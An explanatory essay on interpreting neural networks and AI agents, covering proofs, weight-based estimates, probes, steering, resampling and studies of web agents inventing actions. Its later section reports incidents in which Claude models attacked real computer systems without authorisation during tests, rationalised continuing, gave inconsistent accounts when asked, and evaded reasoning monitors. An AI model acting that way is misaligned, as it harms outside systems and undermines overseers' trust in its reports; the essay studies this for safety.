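Suppose the lists contain four numbers from 0 to 63. Someone could prove the exact accuracy by running the network on all 16.8 million lists ($64^4$), without understanding anything about it. A shorter proof might use the explanation that an attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. For each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers ($64^2$), the prover could calculate from the weights how much more attention the larger one gets. The results put an upper bound on how much the smaller numbers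 can interfere in any list.

If the explanation is inaccurate, the proof is still valid, but it may guarantee an accuracy of only 40 per cent, for instance, when the real accuracy is 99 per cent. A good explanation leads to a short proof with a guarantee close to the real figure. In the experiments, more understanding allowed shorter proofs, and the researchers could use the strength of the guarantee to grade how faithful an explanation was. This also makes it less of a problem that a model can have more than one explanation, because two different explanations can both lead to valid proofs.

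The main obstacle to proving an explanation right is the small differences between the explanation and the actual weights. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the answer in the wrong direction. Suppose there are 10,000 differences, each of which can raise or lower a score by 0.01. In the worst case they change the score by 100. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and typically change it by about 1 ($0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000}$). The worst case may be so unlikely that it never occurs in practice, but it can still make the guarantee useless.

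The researchers studied only one-layer transformers without feed-forward parts, and the proofs taught them nothing new about how the networks worked. A proof about a language model would also require a formal statement of what to prove, and "does not deceive the user" is harder to define mathematically than "names the largest number".

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

One way to get around the worst case is to give up proof and calculate what a network will typically do. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, was trying to estimate networks' behaviour from their weights without running them on sample inputs.

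A single neuron shows why this might work. Suppose its inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average activation is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x)\right]=\frac{\|w\|}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

where $\|w\|$ is the length of its weight vector. With weights of 3 and 4, the length is 5 and the average is about 2.0. Nobody has to run the neuron to find this out. The same approach gives the probability of rare events. This neuron's activation exceeds 25 about once in 3.5 million inputs, and someone relying on random tests would need about ten million of them to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen once.

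With more neurons, the calculation has to account for how they are related. In the XOR network, if all four inputs are equally likely, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each active a quarter of the time. An estimate that treated them as unrelated would predict that at least one is active 44 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 50 per cent because they are never active together. Knowing that the two neurons respond to opposite inputs corrects the error. Explanations could therefore show their value by making such estimates more accurate than those from random testing with the same amount of computation.

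This standard doesn't require a unique explanation or a search for the smallest circuit, so much of the argument for permanent opacity doesn't apply to it. But an estimate isn't guaranteed to be right. Researchers can check estimates of common behaviour against samples, but they can't do this for rare failures, where estimates would be most useful, unless they have planted the failures in the network themselves. Language models add another difficulty because the estimate needs a mathematical description of the prompts people will send, and real prompts are far less regular than random numbers from a normal distribution.

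## Why explaining a model does not yet explain an agent

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to finish a task and writes 800 tokens at each step. Its model makes 40,000 forward passes, one for each token. An attribution graph, which shows the features that led to an output token, covers one of those passes. If a researcher needed an hour for each graph, explaining the whole task would take about 20 years of full-time work. Many of the graphs would also fail, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

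Most of the tokens an agent generates probably matter very little. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have gone wrong at a single word, while nearly all the other tokens belonged to file paths, punctuation and routine commands. But nobody knows in advance which word to examine, and the agent may have written it many steps before the deletion.

Each pass also depends on what came before, so a single randomly chosen token can lead two runs of the same agent on the same task in different directions. If each step of a 50-step run had a 1 per cent chance of sending the agent down an unusual path, 39 per cent of runs ($1-0.99^{50}$) would take such a path at least once. Even a complete explanation of one run might therefore reveal little about the others.

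### What the usual methods take for granted

Methods for explaining single outputs rest on assumptions that agents tend to break. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, discuss several, including these:

- **A few parts are responsible.** In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because of one word, "keys". An agent's next click may depend on the task, the page, the available options and everything it has already done.
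- **Inputs stay comparable.** Activation patching needs two runs that differ in one respect, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. After a single different click, an agent is on a different page with different options.
- **A decision sits at one moment.** An agent may settle on a plan gradually, several steps before the action that reveals it.

Interpretability tools also have to suit what they are used to study. A sparse autoencoder learns features that are common in its training text. If that text contains no examples of agents at work, the autoencoder may have no feature for tracking a goal or choosing a tool.

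### A search box that was not there

Aghzal and colleagues tested these concerns on a common mistake, in which an agent tries to use an element that isn't on the web page. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model from 2024, as it worked on live websites. At each step, the harness gave it a task, a simplified version of the page and a list of available actions. The model had to write one sentence of reasoning and then copy an action from the list.

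One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. The model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked on a link called "Shop". Of the 2,071 actions it took over 300 tasks, 32.6 per cent were invented in this way.

To see how the mistake developed, the researchers converted the activations of intermediate layers into token predictions, as if each layer were the last. When the model was about to invent an action, the later layers settled on words like "Search", "Find" or "Explore", often after passing through the Chinese word for "search". These predictions seem to reflect a sensible idea of what people usually do on websites, but not the page in question. This describes the mistake well but doesn't explain why the model ignored the list a third of the time and followed it otherwise.

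### Changing the model's components

The researchers next looked for the components responsible. At steps where the model had chosen a valid action, they either amplified one feed-forward layer tenfold or added noise to one attention head. Some of these changes led to invalid actions, but the model wrote meaningless strings of letters and digits, whereas it usually erred by requesting a plausible search box. Damaging a component can garble the output even if that component plays no part in the model's ordinary mistakes.

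They also changed several components at once, strengthening attention heads and weakening feed-forward layers, which had reduced other kinds of made-up output in earlier research. The best of many combinations fixed 8.9 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4 per cent of the valid ones. Another combination fixed 5.9 per cent and spoiled 27.6 per cent.

These results make it unlikely, but not impossible, that a handful of components causes most of the mistakes. Making a component's output larger or smaller is a crude change, so the researchers might have found the right components and altered them in the wrong way.

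### Why the researchers could not build matched runs

Aghzal and colleagues had more success in finding which part of the prompt mattered. When the model wrote "Search", adding noise to the list of actions lowered the probability of that word from about 0.69 to 0.33. Noise in the task description hardly changed it. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time. The probability recovered most at the last layer, but restoring that layer amounts to restoring the answer, so this doesn't show where the mistake arose.

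Knowing that the list matters is also less helpful than knowing that about "Eiffel Tower", because a list of page elements has no single name to replace. The researchers could not tell which of the list's properties led the model to ignore it.

Which part of the prompt mattered varied between steps. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element. In those steps, noise in the list did not change its choice, because it could copy the element from the record of its previous actions.

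Activation patching between a valid and an invented action would need two prompts that are otherwise alike. The researchers tried to create such pairs by deleting the model's chosen action from the list and running the model again. The model invented an action in only 38 per cent of cases. The two runs then diverged quickly. At the next step, the model chose the same action in both runs in 28 per cent of pairs, and the overlap between their pages was 0.52, where 1 would mean exactly the same words. Moving an activation from one run to the other at that point would mix two situations with different pages, options and histories.

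A researcher could compare only the first step of the 38 per cent of pairs that worked. But the model made the mistakes in those pairs after losing its preferred option, so they may have a different cause from the mistakes it makes when a good option is available.

### Predicting and correcting the mistake

Linear probes did much better. Aghzal and colleagues trained them on activations at three points: the end of the prompt, the start of the part of the action that identifies the page element, and the start of the element's name. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.80. This measure is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen invented action a higher score than a randomly chosen valid one:

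$$\text{AUC}=P\left(s_{\text{invented}}>s_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

This probe ranked about four pairs out of five correctly. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1. The AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms a monitor would raise, which depends on the alarm threshold.

The researchers suggest that the mistake is already determined before the model starts writing. The probe might instead recognise pages where the mistake is likely, such as a shop without a visible search box. The steering results fit this second explanation somewhat better. At best, steering at the end of the prompt fixed 41.5 per cent of the invented actions and broke 10.8 per cent of the valid ones. Steering worked best later, when the model had written its sentence of reasoning and was about to identify the page element, fixing 85 per cent and breaking 7 per cent. The best point to correct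 a mistake is therefore not necessarily the point where a probe can first predict it.

If these rates held for all the model's actions, steering would reduce the errors in every 1,000 actions from 326 to about 95. Roughly half of the remaining errors would be new errors caused by steering. The percentages are consistent with a test on only about 41 invented and 129 valid actions, so the true rates could differ by several points. Steering at twice the best strength broke 97 per cent of the valid actions.

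A small change to the prompt weakened the effect. When the researchers replaced the original JSON list with a plain numbered list, the same steering vector fixed 58 per cent of the invented actions instead of 85 per cent, and still broke 7 per cent of the valid ones. The probes also became less accurate.

A probe can pick up whatever accompanies a concept in its training examples, which here may include traces of how the model handles JSON. In a numbered list, those traces would be absent or mean something else, so part of the vector would have no useful effect. The vector still fixed more than half of the mistakes, so it can't consist only of such traces. But developers often change an agent's prompts and tools, and they would have to retest the probe each time.

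Aghzal and colleagues could predict and often prevent invented actions, but they did not find out how the model produces them. A sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features did not help explain them. The ten features that differed most between invented and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated tokens. The researchers applied the autoencoder to only one layer, and it had been trained on ordinary text. They studied one small model and one kind of mistake, and nobody has yet shown whether other agents share the same mechanisms.

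### Changes in the model over a long task

The same model may also work differently late in a task. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, skipped one layer of a model at a time and measured the effect on later layers. If $C_l$ is what layer $l$ normally adds to the residual stream and $\tilde C_l$ is what it adds when layer $s$ is missing, the effect is

$$E(s,l)=\max_p\frac{\|C_l-\tilde C_l\|}{\|C_l\|}$$

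where $p$ ranges over positions in the text. In the first turn of a coding task, skipping a layer mainly affected a few others nearby. By the fourth turn the effects extended across most of the network, and many middle and deep layers that had hardly mattered before had become important. Cui and Luo saw the same change in research tasks and work with tables. It also appeared when one model processed the trajectories of another, so it was not just a reaction to the model's own style of writing.

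They attribute the change to the growing complexity of the task, but length could explain part of it. Later turns come with more text, which gives more chances of a large value because the measure takes the largest change at any position. Comparing the trajectories with equally long texts that involve no agent would help separate the two explanations. In either case, a circuit that explains an agent's first turn may leave out parts of the network that matter in its fourth.

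The models also used their layers differently. Cui and Luo estimated the depth at which a model stops redirecting its residual stream and starts mostly reinforcing what is already there. In Qwen3 this was about 40 per cent of the way through the network on all three kinds of task. In GLM-4.5-Air it was 28 per cent for research but 74 per cent for coding. An explanation of one agent may therefore not apply to another, or even to the same agent on a different kind of task.

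Lampinen and colleagues, cited by Aghzal and colleagues, found that linear representations in language models, which are directions in activation space, can change dramatically over a conversation. If a developer trained a probe to detect false statements using the opening turns of conversations, its readings might be wrong by the thirtieth turn, even if the format and topic stayed the same.

### Following success and failure step by step

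A failed run often contains many good steps. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a simulated household that had to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It went to the right place and searched the shelves, but then decided that the roll was in a drawer that didn't exist. Labeling the whole run a "failure" would hide where the agent went wrong.

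They therefore estimated the prospects of success after every step. From step $t$ they let the agent continue $N$ times and averaged the rewards:

$$r_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i$$

If eight of ten continuations succeed from step 4 but only one of ten from step 5, something probably went wrong at step 5. The researchers used a statistical procedure to label steps with clearly good or bad prospects, then trained a probe for each step and layer to tell the two kinds apart. The agents were versions of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, further trained on the tasks.

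In the household simulation, the probes were right 60 to 95 per cent of the time. In a simulation of school science experiments, they were right at least 83 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of task, and mostly above 70 per cent on unfamiliar ones. These figures may be too optimistic, because the procedure leaves ambiguous steps unlabelled, and those are presumably the hardest to classify. All the household figures are multiples of five, which suggests that each comes from about 20 cases.

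When Kaur and colleagues used their results to steer the science agent towards success at its third step, accuracy improved by only 1.1 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent from a standard form of further training. Aghzal and colleagues found a much larger effect, but they were steering a single choice, which could be corrected immediately. Completing an experiment depends on many later choices, so an agent corrected at step 3 can still go wrong at step 6. Kaur and colleagues call their steering results preliminary because they intervened only once.

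### Fewer features to read

Researchers can also reduce the number of feature activations they have to read. If 64 features are active at each token, the agent's 40,000 tokens produce about 2.6 million activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder that works on the residual stream averaged over a whole turn. If each of the agent's 50 steps were one turn with 64 active features, researchers would have 3,200 activations to read.

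The averaged features also tend to be more informative about the turn as a whole. In one example, a user asked an AI assistant for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it answered 95 instead of 88. The researchers studied this exchange with both kinds of autoencoder, trained on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

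Another language model compared the two kinds of feature and chose the averaged ones as the better description of the turn in 77 per cent of comparisons. But when it had to pick out the turn from ten using only the features, it was right 74 per cent of the time with averaged features and 95 per cent of the time with ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text.

Averaging could easily hide a brief decision. If a feature has an activation of 8 at one token and zero at the other 799, its average is only 0.01. The average also discards the order of events within the turn. Anthropic presents the work as an early result. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary chats, so it may miss the same things in agents as the one Aghzal and colleagues tried.

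### Tracing an action to earlier text

Instead of looking inside the model, researchers can ask which earlier event made an action likely. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, replay an agent's history one piece at a time. After each piece $C_i$, they calculate how probable the final action $a$ has become. The gain from that piece is

$$g_i=\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_i)-\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1})$$

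If a user's message raises the probability of an action from 2 per cent to 40 per cent, the message has a gain of $\ln(0.40/0.02)$, or about 3.0. Within the pieces with the largest gains, the researchers score individual sentences by how much less probable the action becomes without the sentence, and by how probable the sentence makes the action on its own.

In one example, a financial assistant had instructions to be extremely frugal. The user reported that an expensive laptop had saved money and helped earn $800. The assistant later recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this advice mainly to the user's report about the laptop. The assistant had made no technical error, so a method that looks only for failed steps would have found nothing to explain.

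Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight trajectories they had built for the purpose. In 94 per cent of cases, which fits 15 out of 16, the top-ranked sentence was one that five human annotators had also picked. This is encouraging, but the annotators judged which sentences looked influential, and a plausible explanation need not match what happened in the network, as Claude's account of its addition shows.

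The method can also credit the wrong source when the same information appears twice. Many of Aghzal and colleagues' web agents could have copied a page element either from the current list or from their earlier actions. The method would credit most of the gain to whichever source came first in the replay, even if the model used the other.

### What Anthropic learned from four incidents

Investigators of real incidents need to explain the behaviour of agents that nobody designed as test cases. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

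In July, Anthropic said that Claude apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Claude had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. In September the company withdrew the explanation, admitting that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The most informative new evidence came from resampling. Investigators return to a chosen point in the transcript, edit one piece of information and let the model continue many times from both the original and the edited version. They then compare how often each version leads the model to do something harmful. This avoids much of the difficulty that Aghzal and colleagues had with matched runs, because both versions share the same history up to the edit, and later differences between individual runs matter less when the investigators compare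 rates. The method takes many runs. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a rate of 80 per cent from one of 60 per cent requires about 80 continuations of each version.

Resampling gave different results for the three models that Anthropic studied in depth.

Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When the investigators made it clearer that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Whether the systems were real therefore affected its actions less than its reasoning implied.

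An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, but in most of the reruns it continued. The written explanation for the original run may be accurate and still be a poor guide to what the model usually does.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This is good evidence that its assumption that it had permission contributed to its behaviour.

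Anthropic concludes that the models acted recklessly and that their reasoning was biased, in that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Part of the case for bias is that separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when they saw each tool result in isolation. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the copies presumably had not been told that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a reason to suspect a simulation.

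Evidence from inside the models contributed little. For Mythos 5, it "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. The investigators of the July incident at OpenAI had no access to activations, so missing data could explain what they were unable to determine. But Anthropic had the weights, the activations and the full reasoning for Mythos 5, and still could not say with any confidence what the model believed. Asking the model afterwards did not settle the question, because its answers were inconsistent and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them.

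Anthropic also did not find a single cause in the models' training. Some transcripts from reinforcement learning contained biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on. Adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced it, but that doesn't show what caused the problem.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their results don't show how they would act against real systems.

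Anthropic was investigating its own products, so outside confirmation matters. It published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to staff and further transcripts. Anthropic also withdrew an explanation that made its models look better, which counts in favour of the new one.

### Whether an explanation of the whole system is enough

Explaining the system around a model may make it unnecessary to explain the model itself. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods for explaining static models are poorly suited to agents, and that developers should build in ways to trace decisions at every stage, from forming goals to evaluating results. Such explanations refer to prompts, permissions, tools, memory and messages between agents, which people can read.

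It works well for some of the cases above. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet, as intended. An engineer can cut off that access without knowing anything about activations. The invented page elements are even simpler to handle, because the harness could compare each action with the list and reject any that isn't on it. Unlike steering, this check would never break a valid action, although the model might then choose a valid link that is useless for the task.

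System-level explanations are harder to find when the failure is less obvious. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to read transcripts of failed tasks and identify the earliest step that caused the failure. The best result was 52 per cent correct on short transcripts, which averaged nine steps, and 39 per cent on longer ones, which averaged 29. Both results are well above chance, but an investigator who relied on them would blame the wrong step about half the time or more. The models were better at identifying which agent in a group was responsible, with up to 82 per cent correct on the long transcripts.

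Internal evidence may help even here. Zheng and colleagues had smaller open-weight models read the same transcripts and trained probes on their activations. On the short transcripts, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model named the faulty step at most 14 per cent of the time when asked, while a probe on its activations found it 48 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the models contain information that their answers leave out. However, the probes were trained on labelled examples of failures and the models were not, so some of the gap could come from patterns in those examples, such as failures tending to occur early. The researchers also strengthened the link between attention heads that focus on the faulty step and heads that write the answer. This raised the Qwen model's own accuracy to 30 per cent, which is better evidence that the model already contained some of the information.

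A readable record can also be misleading. Anthropic tested monitors that review an agent's reasoning after the event and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors designed to block harmful actions as they happen did catch the behaviour. Zhu and colleagues' proposal therefore works best if the record includes the agent's actions and their effects as well as its stated reasons.

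The most important limit of a system-level explanation is that it may not predict what a different model would do. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the models had internet access they were not supposed to have. This configuration mistake explains how they could reach real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 responded to clues about permission while Mythos 5 largely disregarded signs that its targets were real. A company about to put a new model into the same harness needs to know which of these tendencies the model has. For now, resampling and other behavioural tests show this better than internal tools do, but only for situations someone has thought to test.

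The methods could also be used in sequence. Aghzal and colleagues argue that explaining agents requires both behavioural analysis and mechanistic interpretability. Investigators could track how an action's probability changed from step to step to find the few steps that seem to have mattered, then use resampling to check whether editing those steps changes the outcome. They would then need attribution graphs or probes for perhaps a few hundred tokens instead of 40,000. Nobody yet knows how reliable this would be. According to Aghzal and colleagues, the field has no benchmark of agent failures for testing such explanations, and it would need one in which researchers already know what triggered each failure.
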